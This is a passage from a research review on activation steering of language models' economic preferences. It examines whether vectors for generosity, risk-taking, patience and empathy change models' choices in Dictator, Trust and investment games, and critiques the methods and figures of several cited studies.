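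The System 2 features may simply be closer to the answer, so this result does not show that the model has to deliberate in order to be generous. System 2 features are relatively more common in layers 21 to 26, while System 1 features are more common in layers 13 to 21. Arithmetic problems and the Dictator Game also both end in a number, so features that help the model produce numbers could easily be labeled System 2.

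Another comparison tests more directly whether giving is tied to warmth. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues listed the ten tokens it promotes most strongly and checked them for keywords. They classified features that promote words like "split", "half", "zero" or "keep" as strategy features, and those that promote words like "sorry", "afraid", "happy" or "love" as sentiment features. Patching the strategy features changed giving substantially, but patching the sentiment features had almost no effect.

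This suggests that Llama can change how much it gives without changing much of its emotional vocabulary. But the comparison is biased toward strategy. The strategy keywords include "0", "50" and "half", which are practically answers to the question, and a feature that matched both keyword lists counted as strategy. Emotion words are also a poor measure of warmth toward another person. And because the model could answer only with a number, the experiment can't show whether its tone would have changed too.

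### One vector, several games

Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features labeled System 1 or System 2 into one steering vector, using the differences between their values under the generous and selfish prompts. They added this vector while the model answered the neutral prompt. Positive steering concentrated the answers on the equal split, and negative steering moved them toward zero.

The same vector raised or lowered giving in games that were not used to derive it. These included offers in the Ultimatum Game, contributions in the Public Goods Game, and gifts in versions of the Dictator Game where each dollar given up was worth 25 cents or $4 to the recipient. The vector also shifted choices about risk and delay, which involve no other person. The Trust Game is especially informative because Llama was much less generous there to begin with. It sent 16.4% of its money without steering,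 43.2% with positive steering, and 2.8% with negative steering of the same strength.

As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues tried the vector on three unrelated numerical questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs $2, but it costs $1. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to any of the three.

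This rules out steering that disturbs every number the model gives, but the puzzles each have one correct answer. Steering could still pull the model's answer toward 50 or toward 0 when the question leaves the number open, as the Dictator Game does. The prompts don't exclude this, because a larger number meant more money for others in every game where the model could give some away. Asking how much the model would *keep* would have been a better control, because a generosity vector should lower that number and a vector for large numbers should raise it.

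### A vector that mostly worked one way

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built their altruism vector from moral advice instead of a money game. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 dilemmas about subjects such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. They collected answers to each dilemma under five instructions to put other people first and five to protect one's own interests. GPT-4.1-mini rated the altruism of every answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less. They ran these answers through Qwen, averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, and took the difference between the two groups at layer 20 of 28.

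They then steered Qwen in six games, including the Dictator, Ultimatum and Trust Games, and asked it for a decision and a brief justification. In a fishing game, two players fish in the same lake, and the stock collapses if together they take more than 100 fish. In the Apology Game, the model has previously cost the other player $100 and chooses how much to pay in return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In its usual form, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

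Without steering, Qwen gave away $15 out of $100 in the Dictator Game. With the altruism vector at a strength of 3, it gave $55. It also offered more in the Ultimatum Game and paid more in the Apology Game. Nobody with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would give more than half, so an average of $55 means that at least some of the steered answers reflect something other than a dislike of inequality. This could be real altruism in the economist's sense, or just an effect of steering the model too strongly.

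Negative steering was much less effective. Down to a strength of −2, Qwen's choices became slightly more selfish. Beyond that, the amounts it gave in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games went back up. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie on different axes, in which case removing altruism doesn't add selfishness.

Sun and Zhang had already noticed something similar without steering. When they put the self-interested instructions before the games, the altruism ratings of Qwen's answers and the positions of its activations along the vector were about the same as with no instructions. Only the altruistic instructions made a clear difference. They acknowledge that this could also mean Qwen is self-interested by default, so telling it to be selfish changes little.

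### Sounding generous and being generous

Steering also changed how Qwen explained itself. In the Dictator Game, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per response at a strength of 3, but only 0.02 times without steering and never at −3. "Utility" became less common as the strength rose, appearing 1.5 times at −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at 3. So the altruism vector made the model's language warmer as well as making it give more money. The vector came from whole passages of advice about caring for others, so it almost certainly captured some of their vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the moment before the model wrote a number, which may be why emotion words seemed to matter so little in their results.

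But words and choices did not always change together. At a strength of −3, Qwen's responses mentioned utility far more than usual, but it gave away more than it did at −2. In the Apology Game, the altruism ratings from GPT-4.1-mini tripled between strengths of 0 and 5, while the amount paid rose by only 50%. Relying on the ratings would have greatly overestimated the change in behaviour.

The gap was even wider for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector the same way, contrasting advice to give second chances with advice to hold people accountable and be cautious. They tested it in eight scenarios, including a Trust Game against a partner who had previously returned nothing. Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in all eight. Yet Qwen's choices became less forgiving in the Trust Game scenarios, in a scenario where it chose between a reliable and an unreliable partner,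 and in one where it could pay $5 to make a cheating player lose $15.

The Trust Game responses help explain this. The strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. The unsteered model more often expressed sympathy for the partner's difficulties and mentioned how much it could gain if the partner returned the money. Part of what looked like forgiveness in the unsteered model may therefore have reflected the prospect of profit. This explanation can't account for the costly punishment, though, because paying to hurt someone is hard to interpret as cautious reconciliation.

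Any generosity vector has the same problem in the Trust Game, where a player may transfer more out of generosity or out of optimism about the partner. To separate the two motives, Sun and Zhang built another vector for *expected* altruism from instructions to predict that people will be generous or selfish. They then asked Qwen to predict what the other player would do. The expectation vector shifted these predictions more than the altruism vector did, and more reliably in the intended direction.

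Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own altruism and other people's in partly distinct ways. This is plausible, but the expectation vector was made from predictions, which gives it an advantage on a test of predictions. The conclusion would be more convincing if this vector also left the model's own gifts in the Dictator Game unchanged, but the comparison they describe covers only predictions. Llama's increase from 16.4% to 43.2% in the Trust Game could therefore still partly reflect optimism about the partner.

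### How much room each model had

The two vectors differ in almost every respect, and so do the models' starting points.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
| Contrast | "Generous" and "selfish" decision makers | Putting others first and protecting one's own interests |
| Source of the vector | Prompts for the Dictator Game | Answers to 50 moral dilemmas |
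| Activations | Last token of the prompt, selected features in many layers | Average over the answer, one layer |
| Form of the answer | A number | A decision and a justification |
| Dictator giving without steering | 46.4% | 15% |

We don't know why Llama starts out so much more generous. The models might really differ, but the wording and the request for a justification could also matter. Qwen gives $15, so it can't reduce its gift by more than $15, while Llama gives 46.4% and can add only 3.6 points before it reaches an equal split. Each model moved furthest in the direction where it had much more room, Llama down and Qwen up.

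Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide a way to estimate how much this matters. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say things that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and measured the probability p that its answer matched the persona. Steering at a given strength added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, and the same amount of steering changes it much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Their formula, which also accounts for examples in the prompt, predicted the model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.98 on data they had not used for fitting.

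We can roughly estimate what to expect from a single scale by treating the share of money given as a probability, though it isn't one. When Qwen's giving rose from 15% to 55%, the log-odds rose by 1.94. An equal fall in log-odds from 15% would lower giving to about 2.5%. So even on a perfectly symmetric scale, giving would rise by $40 but fall by only $12.50.

The same calculation can be done for Llama if we suppose that it chose only between giving nothing and splitting equally. Its average giving of 46.4% would then mean that it split the money equally 93% of the time. The word "generous" raised this to 98% and "selfish" lowered it to 44%. "Selfish" had nine times the effect of "generous" in percentage points of money given, but only about twice the effect in log-odds (2.79 against 1.44). Llama's high starting point accounts for most of the asymmetry, though perhaps not all of it.

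Evidence from other traits also suggests that a model's default behaviour limits how much steering appears to do. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered two open-weight models toward 53 traits. Nine traits of AI agents, such as resourcefulness, were already strong in both models, and steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other. General traits such as sarcasm and optimism, many of which started low, rose by an average of 21.4 and 11.3 points respectively. The study did not steer away from any trait, so it doesn't show whether traits that start low have similarly little room to fall.

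However, a low baseline can't fully explain Qwen's result. Llama's baseline transfer in the Trust Game was 16.4%, close to Qwen's in the Dictator Game, and negative steering still lowered it to 2.8%. In log-odds, that fall (1.92) was larger than the rise from positive steering (1.36). Negative steering can evidently work from a low baseline, at least with a vector built from an explicit contrast between "generous" and "selfish".

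Sun and Zhang's negative instructions were mostly milder. One of the five called for choices that "maximize personal advantage", but others focused more on protecting one's time and resources, and one stressed "reciprocity and fair exchange". Pushing Qwen hard toward this pole might bring fairness into its choices, and a fair share of $100 would be more than $15.

Unlike a lack of room, this could explain why giving rose again beyond a strength of −2. Another possibility is that the model was breaking down. Sun and Zhang found that strong steering in either direction made the answers less coherent. The reasoning sometimes didn't match the final choice, and the answers occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found that their regular S-curve held only for moderate strengths.

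When giving is close to the minimum, mistaken answers tend to raise the average. If 90% of answers give $5 and the other 10% are confused numbers that average $50, mean giving is $9.50, nearly double the amount in the coherent answers. Sun and Zhang don't report steering with random vectors of the same length, which would have helped separate such errors from a real effect of the altruism vector.

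### A two-way dial in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) steered a model that starts near the middle. Without steering, Llama-3-8B had a 39% probability of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Moving it along a single direction could raise this to 97% or lower it to 0.5%, though the 97% came at steering strengths where the model's writing had already deteriorated. They also tried a gentler method, which fixed the model's position along the direction at one layer and one token. This moved cooperation steadily between 0% and 93%, and the text stayed fluent.

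They explain Sun and Zhang's result by proposing that positive steering amplifies a process already active in the model, while negative steering can only suppress it. Their own numbers don't fit this very well, because suppression was, if anything, easier. A strength of −5 was enough to make Llama defect almost always, whereas a strength of +5 raised cooperation only from 39% to 51%.

The experiment shows that a strong two-way effect is possible from a middling baseline. It is less clear whether the effect concerns generosity, because cooperation in this game also depends on what the model expects from the other player, and the prompts included a history of earlier rounds. The effect also seems closely tied to vocabulary. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the internal pattern they had linked to cooperation disappeared. When they extracted the direction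 again from new prompts, the result was almost at right angles to the original, and fixing the model's reading along it had little effect.

### Why steering both ways doesn't settle it

Even if adding a vector made a model more generous and subtracting it made the model more selfish, this would not prove that selfish and generous are two ends of one scale. Suppose a model stores generosity in one number and selfishness in another. Neutral text has the activations (0, 0), generous text (4, 0) and selfish text (0, 4), so the two traits are at right angles. The difference between generous and selfish text is (4, −4). Adding half of this vector to neutral text gives (2, −2), which is more generous and less selfish. Subtracting half gives (−2, 2), which is less generous and more selfish. The vector works in both directions because it combines both traits. Zhang and colleagues used a vector of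 this form, so their results fit either one scale or two separate traits.

Now suppose the "selfish" examples hardly differ from neutral text. The difference is then close to (4, 0), and subtracting half of it gives (−2, 0), which is less generosity than normal text ever shows but no more selfishness. This may be roughly what happened in Sun and Zhang's experiment, since their self-interested instructions barely changed Qwen's behaviour in the games. We would expect weak negative steering with two axes, but also with a single scale on which Qwen starts near the selfish end.

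The SAE features don't show whether selfish and generous are two ends of one scale either. Zhang and colleagues found some features that promote "split" and "50" and others that promote "zero". These could be separate representations of fairness and self-interest, but they could also be opposite ends of one scale, because a feature's activation can't be negative and an SAE will often need two features to represent both ends.

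A vector aimed at selfishness can make a model more selfish. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3-8B choose between two ways of dividing money in 240 different situations, and used 1,200 choices to estimate how much weight the model put on its own payoff, the total payoff, equality, and doing better than the other player. A vector that contrasted a self-interested person with an altruistic one raised the weight on the model's own payoff from 0.557 to 0.880. The vector was an ordinary difference of averages, and its selfish pole explicitly disregarded how others are affected. The resistance to "self-interested" steering that *PERSONA* reported is therefore not universal. For the purchasing agent, a vector for self-interest looks like a better choice than a reversed vector for altruism.

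Wang and colleagues also built separate vectors for two traits that people might call generosity. The social welfare vector raised the weight on total payoff from 0.086 to 0.387, and the inequality aversion vector raised the weight on equality from 0.085 to 0.388. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because there was no separate set of choices to check them on. The reported results cover only the trait that each vector targeted, so they don't show whether the self-interest vector also lowered the weights on total payoff and equality. Similar drops in both would have supported a single scale, while a drop in only one would have meant that "generous" is not a single trait opposite "selfish".

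There is little reason yet to think that selfishness and generosity are separate axes. Qwen's low starting point, the mostly mild negative instructions and the loss of coherence can together explain what Sun and Zhang observed, and negative steering worked well on Llama. A single scale is the simpler description of how these models divide money, but it is still an assumption that they represent the choice that way.

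A direct test would subtract the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a generous prompt and from those for a selfish prompt, giving one vector for each trait. The two vectors should point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine close to −1, if the traits are ends of one scale, and have a cosine near 0 if the traits lie on separate axes. The neutral prompt would also need an adjective, as in "a tall decision maker". Otherwise both vectors would include the effect of adding any adjective, which would make them look more alike than they are.

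## Whether generosity, risk-taking and patience move together

The vector that made Llama-3.1-8B more or less generous also changed how the model handled gambles and delayed payments, even though those tasks don't affect anyone else's money. If this holds in general, engineers who make a purchasing agent tougher on price might also change whether it chooses a cheap but unreliable supplier, or how long it waits for a discount. In people, altruism is only weakly related to risk-taking and patience.

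### Steering risk and measuring patience

In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen gave several models lotteries, choices between earlier and later payments, and Dictator Games. The models tended to avoid risk and to prefer earlier payments. Leng and Nguyen then used prompts that called for cautious or risky answers to train a sparse linear probe, a formula that predicts a trait from a small number of activations. The probe produced a single "risk axis", and a model's position along it predicted its lottery choices.

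Steering along the risk axis also changed the models' discount rates. A discount rate is the extra return someone needs to wait, so a person who is indifferent between $100 today and $110 in a year has a rate of 10%. Steering toward risk-seeking lowered the rate, making the models more patient, and steering toward caution raised it. Selfishness in the Dictator Game increased only weakly, and by different amounts in different models. Leng and Nguyen conclude that one direction controls both risk-taking and patience, while social preferences are largely separate. Their one-page conference abstract doesn't give the sizes of these effects.

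They found that risk-seeking and patience went together in the steered models, and describe this as the reverse of the human pattern, in which cautious people are more patient. But the human evidence is mixed. In the global survey by Falk and colleagues, people who take more risks are also slightly more patient.

The models may not have become more patient, because a change in risk attitude alone can alter the implied discount rate. Economists usually represent risk aversion by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose an agent gets a utility of √x from x dollars and values utility in a year at 10/11 of utility today. It is indifferent between $100 now and $121 in a year, since √100 = 10 and 10/11 × √121 = 10. A researcher who looks only at the dollars will report a discount rate of 21%. If steering then makes the agent neutral toward risk, so that its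 utility is x, but leaves its patience unchanged, it will be indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year, and the implied rate will fall to 10%. To rule this out, researchers have to estimate risk attitude and patience together.

Another difficulty is that waiting is often a gamble. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a job search to measure patience. Each day the model receives a wage offer. It can accept that wage permanently, or collect unemployment benefit and see the next offer. Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and the offers are $100 or $200 with equal probability. An agent that values tomorrow's dollar at less than 50 cents should accept $100, and a more patient one should hold out for $200. The average estimates for the models were between 20 and 80 cents. Even at 80 cents, a dollar a week away is worth only 21 cents today, so these models were far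 less patient than people usually are.

Cook and colleagues found that steering Microsoft's Phi 4 with a vector for risk tolerance greatly changed its estimated patience. The same kind of vector had no effect on Google's Gemma 3. The patience estimates came from a job search in which the imaginary worker might die on any day, so holding out for a better wage required a tolerance for risk as well as patience. Vectors for patience worked about as well as vectors for risk tolerance, and Cook and colleagues could not tell which of the two the models were responding to.

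### Why a weak vector can hide a link

The weak effect on giving is informative only because Leng and Nguyen's vector clearly changed other choices. Building a vector that changes choices is hard. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried three methods on Gemma-2-9B. The simplest took the average difference in activations between words associated with risk and words associated with safety.

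The other two methods started from Gemma's own evaluations of gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. In one, Gemma gave the sure amount it rated as equal in value to each gamble. In the other, it made 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round and was paired with a new random one, so over time the sequence showed which gambles Gemma tended to choose. The researchers then ran a regression to predict Gemma's valuation of a gamble from the model's activations, and used the regression weights as the steering vector.

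They tested the vectors on four classic choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, or a 5% chance of losing $100 against a sure loss of $5. Both vectors built from the model's evaluations made the model gamble more when added and less when subtracted. The vector built from words had little effect, so it would have been no use for testing whether changes in risk-taking also affect giving.

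Even the vectors that worked may capture something other than risk tolerance. The regression predicted how attractive a gamble was to Gemma, so adding the resulting vector might make gambles more attractive rather than make the model more tolerant of risk. The vector from the 3,000 choices also worked best at layer 39 when the model chose between gambles, but at layer 8 when it rated how risky real-world events were. Taking a risk and judging its size may therefore depend on different parts of the computation.

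### Steering generosity and measuring risk and patience

Zhang and colleagues instead applied their generosity vector to two tasks that each involve $100. In the risk task, Llama decides how much to put into an asset that is equally likely to double the investment or lose it all, and keeps the rest. In the time task, it decides how much to invest for a year at 10% and receives the rest today. They plot the effect of steering in both tasks but don't report averages. They relate the effect to evidence that people's preferences in different economic domains can be correlated.

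This is compatible with Leng and Nguyen, because spillover can run in only one direction. The generosity vector came from prompts about dividing a sum of money, so it can include anything the model uses to divide money. The risk axis came from prompts about risky and cautious choices, which needn't involve dividing anything.

The tasks are also very similar in form to the Dictator Game. In all of them, the model splits $100 and states how much to give away, bet or invest rather than keep for now. A vector that makes the model part with more money would raise all these numbers, even if its attitudes to risk and delay stayed the same. A pull toward 50, which is a compromise answer in all three tasks, could also distort the results. Double or nothing at even odds has the same expected value as keeping the money, so an agent with any aversion to risk should bet nothing, and one that enjoys risk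 should bet everything. In the time task, an agent that cares only about total discounted dollars should invest everything if its discount rate is below 10%, and nothing if it is above.

Leng and Nguyen's result is probably the better guide, because they tested several models and because a lottery resembles a gift less than Zhang and colleagues' investment tasks do. Generosity and risk-taking therefore look mostly separate. The evidence would be stronger if a generosity vector also failed to change a model's choices between two described lotteries or between two payments on different dates, since neither choice involves dividing a sum.

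### Training a model to be ethical

Training may link traits that steering does not. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times. In one task, the model has $10 and decides how much to bet, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the amount bet. Betting all $10 gives the highest average gain, $1.55. Some models always bet everything, while others bet nothing or a token amount. In the other tasks, the models described their attitude to risk, rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, chose among six gambles, and divided money in a realistic investment scenario.

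Models with higher ratings for safety or ethics tended to take fewer risks. To test whether ethical training causes this caution, Ouyang and colleagues trained models further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. Their analysis covered GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It used difference-in-differences, which compares changes between groups to cancel out shifts common to all of them. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, so a model that had bet $5 would then bet between $4.60 and $4.90. The extra caution remained even when the researchers told the models to be more willing to take risks.

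This is good evidence that ethical training can change economic preferences, but it doesn't show that generosity leads to caution. A model can be harmless, helpful and honest without giving away any of its own money. Training for harmlessness usually also rewards a model for declining doubtful requests, and some of the thoroughly trained models refused to invest at all. A model that has learned to avoid gambling will look risk-averse in a betting task regardless of how it weighs the odds. The effect is also the opposite of the weak pattern in humans, where more altruistic people are slightly more willing to take risks. Measuring Dictator Game gifts in the same models before and after training would show whether they became more generous as well as more cautious.

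### Are there any stable preferences to entangle?

A sceptic could object that models have no stable attitude to risk or to other people's payoffs. If their choices depend mainly on the wording, two "preferences" may move together only because the prompts used to measure them are similar.

Cook and colleagues provide evidence on both sides. Most of the models they tested offered close to an even split in the Dictator Game, whatever the size of the sum. The researchers fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to these offers and found a stronger dislike of inequality than in people. The formula's β, which measures dislike of being ahead, was between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with estimates and about 0.17 for the other, Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it offered nothing every time. The human averages that Cook and colleagues cite are below 0.5 for both β and α, which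 measures dislike of being behind.

A β above 1 is strange, because a player with such preferences would destroy some of their own money just to be less far ahead. Fehr and Schmidt excluded such values, and the offers don't require them. Cook and colleagues assume that the probability of an offer depends on its utility divided by a noise level, λ. From the offers, we can estimate only how quickly the probability falls on either side of an even split. These two rates are (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, which aren't enough to determine α, β and λ separately. For Phi 4, the published estimates are about β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 0.31, but β = 0.99, α = 0.66 and λ = 0.16 would predict the same offers. We can still conclude that β is above 0.5 for the models that favour an even split over a smaller gift. That is higher than the human average, but how much higher is unclear.

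The preference for an even split also depends on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.2 suggested giving about 6% when it advised the dictator and about 51% when the prompt described the game in the third person and told it to play the dictator. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were about 1% and 45%. Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer a buyer a discount but receives the full price if the buyer refuses. A selfish player's best offer is still zero, and both Llama 4 models now chose it.

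But the mask changes the relationship between the parties as well as the wording. Giving an institutional buyer a discount differs from sharing a windfall with a stranger, and most people would probably treat the two differently too. Even changing a single verb affects how people play the dictator game. A model that shares in one setting and bargains in the other could have a stable preference that takes the relationship into account.

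Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report a kind of instability that is harder to explain away. They had twelve models choose between portfolios described only by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely returns vary. They then fitted the formula

V = μ − b × (σ² + μ²)

where b measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with b between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose the choice is between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35%. The riskier portfolio has the higher value if b is below 7/1,244, or about 0.0056. Qwen3-8B, at 0.003, would usually take it, while Ministral 3, at 0.011, would usually take the safer one.

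The models always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But changes that should have been irrelevant often affected their choices. When two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The open-weight models chose by position in 42% of cases when the portfolios were about equally attractive, in 14% of ordinary trade-offs between risk and return, and never when one portfolio was better in both respects.

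Wording also mattered, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the generosity experiment. Its b was 0.0091 with the main prompt, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording, and 0.00015 when Buchanan and Foster put the same facts in a compact list. The last value is sixty times smaller than the first and indicates near indifference to risk. For Gemma 4, a larger model, b stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

However, Llama's behaviour changed much less than b. Return and risk both had little influence on its choices, so b is a ratio of two small numbers. For the two portfolios in the example, the fitted formula gives Llama a 46% chance of taking the riskier one with the main prompt and 53% with the compact list. Since both are close to 50%, Llama may barely have a risk attitude in this task, rather than one that changes dramatically.

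Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, say models have a remarkably stable "risk persona", because each model's decisions were consistent across tasks and stakes. Both findings can be right, since a model can be more cautious than most others across five tasks and still give different answers when someone rewords one of them.

### What steering can show when wording matters

A steering experiment compares responses to the same prompt with and without the vector, so it works even if the baseline varies from prompt to prompt. If a vector raises both gifts and bets under one pair of prompts, it has changed both choices, but it is an open question whether they would also move together under other prompts.

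Steering can also change a model's preference for one label, so that preference needs to be measured separately. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing A over B are 1.4 when A is the safe portfolio and 0.6 when A is the risky one. The average, 1.0, is its preference for the letter A, and half the difference, 0.4, is its preference for safety. If steering raises both figures by 0.6, only the preference for the letter A has increased, but someone who tested only the first order would think that the model had become more cautious. Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and used half the difference, and steering studies can easily do the same.

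Researchers can also start from a more consistent model. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B toward risk aversion levels of b = 0.0001 and b = 0.0045. On new portfolios, the copies showed levels of 0.000087 and 0.00456, and they had almost no preference between labels when the portfolios were identical. These copies would be well suited to tests with the Dictator Game and choices about delayed payments, since their risk attitudes differ by a known amount.

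The remaining step is to repeat an experiment with several wordings and see whether the spillover keeps its sign. Its size will vary anyway, because the same push moves a model further when it is near indifference. Cook and colleagues have a result of this kind for generosity. They built a vector from the currency-trading version of the game by contrasting a "rationally optimizing agent" with a "fair and equitable agent", then applied it to the ordinary Dictator Game. Offers moved toward zero or toward half, depending on the direction of the push. With an extreme push, even Gemma 3 began to share. The two versions produce very different offers, yet a direction found in one also controls giving in the other, which is hard to reconcile with the view that giving depends only on the wording. The link from generosity to risk and patience hasn't been tested comparably, because Zhang and colleagues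 used a single wording for each of those two tasks.

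## Whether empathy is one direction and whether it changes behaviour

Spillover could also start from empathy, as when the customer-service model becomes more empathetic and then gives refunds it shouldn't. For that to happen, steering toward empathy has to change what the model does with money as well as how it talks. Researchers have found empathy directions in several small models, but they have mostly tested them on replies to people in distress, where the model can be sympathetic without spending anyone's money.

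### Giving up a task to help someone

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines empathy as the willingness to help someone even if this means abandoning a requested goal. In the Protector scenario, for example, the model is supposed to collect coins efficiently but sees one person harassing another.

To find a direction for this trait, Cadile had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo write 50 pairs of responses to five such scenarios. They were told to put compassion above efficiency in one response of each pair and to aim for maximum effectiveness in the other. Cadile ran 35 of the pairs through three other models and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of response. Those models were Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5-7B, and Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B.

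On the other 15 pairs, these directions detected empathy almost perfectly. Cadile measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random empathic response scores higher than a random non-empathic one (0.5 for guessing). It was 1.0 at the best layer in Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 in Dolphin. But this test was easy because the two kinds of response differ in many ways. The top 5% of 100 random directions Cadile tried in Phi-3 scored at least 0.857.

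The score for Phi-3 stayed at 1.0 after Cadile deleted 41 words such as "compassion" from the test responses. The score could still depend on vocabulary, because other words also indicate the topic. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar test on emotions, using averages of fixed word vectors that ignore word order and context. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the averages' performance by only about one point.

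The probes (directions used for detection) did much worse on a different set of texts, 12 responses generated by Phi-3 with human empathy scores from 0 to 2. Phi-3's own probe correlated with those scores at 0.71, but cross-model agreement was −0.06 for Qwen's probe and 0.18 for Dolphin's. When Cadile used Qwen's probe to classify the responses as empathic or non-empathic, it was right 42% of the time.

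If probes agree on one set of texts but disagree on another, at least some of them are probably detecting something other than empathy, such as the style Claude and GPT-4 use when told to be compassionate. We could then infer little about Phi-3 from a link between the "empathy direction" and generosity in Qwen, because the two models' directions might represent different traits.

Chance is a more likely explanation for the difference between Qwen's and Phi-3's correlations than Cadile's, which is that the models all represent empathy but use different coordinates. With 12 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.53 for Qwen's correlation and from 0.23 to 0.91 for Phi-3's, so the two models may differ much less than they appear to. Different coordinates would explain why a direction can't be copied from one model to another, but not why the correlations differ. Phi-3's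 activations have 3,072 entries and Qwen's have 3,584, so each probe must have read its own model's activations.

The effect of steering varied by model. Cadile reports success in 65% of tests on Qwen and 62% on Phi-3, and both models stayed coherent even under strong steering. In the Protector scenario, Qwen put the coins first when steered away from empathy and intervened to help the victim when steered toward it. Dolphin responded to steering toward empathy 94% of the time, but steering it away produced empty answers, fragments of code and the word "move" repeated many times. The paper doesn't define success precisely. If it means any shift in the intended direction, chance alone would give about 50%. Qwen and Phi-3 both scored 50% in a scenario about a suicidal person.

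It is also somewhat unclear what the vector changes. The prompts contrasted compassion with efficiency, so the vector combines more concern for people with less concern for the task. Adding it to a purchasing agent might make the agent give weight to a supplier's failed harvest, or just negotiate less hard with everyone.

### Three parts of a supportive reply

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided empathy into parts before they looked for directions. They used EPITOME, a scheme for rating replies in online peer support. An emotional reaction expresses warmth or concern, an interpretation shows an understanding of the person's situation, and an exploration asks about it. For someone who has lost a job, these might be "I'm so sorry", "You must be worried about the rent" and "What happened at work?" Emotional reactions are close to affective empathy,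 and interpretations are close to cognitive empathy.

A classifier trained on human ratings scores each part from 0 to 2. For each part, Ha and colleagues took 100 human-written replies that showed it and 100 that didn't, and computed a vector as the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token. They did this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. At layer 15, each vector raised the score for its own part in all three models. The table shows the cosines between the vectors at that layer and how adding the exploration vector changed all three scores.

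| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, emotional reaction and exploration | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Cosine, emotional reaction and interpretation | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| Cosine, exploration and interpretation | −0.45 | −0.46 | −0.53 |
| Change in exploration (the target) | +0.57 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Change in emotional reaction | −0.225 | −0.015 | −0.04 |
| Change in interpretation | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

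The three parts of empathy do not share a single direction. Their cosines would all be close to 1 if they did, but interpretation points partly away from the other two. Pushing toward exploration lowered both of the other scores in every model. On Mistral, interpretation fell by twice as much as exploration rose.

The most surprising result is that the exploration vector lowered Llama's emotional-reaction score by 0.225. The vectors for exploration and emotional reaction are nearly at right angles, and their small positive cosine would, if anything, predict a slight rise. The intended shift in exploration was 0.57, so the entanglement ratio is 0.39. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may take up space that the reply would otherwise have used for sympathy. Qwen's results fit this explanation, because its emotional-reaction score fell from 1.365 to 0.895 when it was prompted to reflect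 the person's situation and add a question. But the same prompt raised Llama's exploration score from 0.12 to 1.22 without lowering its emotional-reaction score, so competition for space is not enough to explain the vector's effect.

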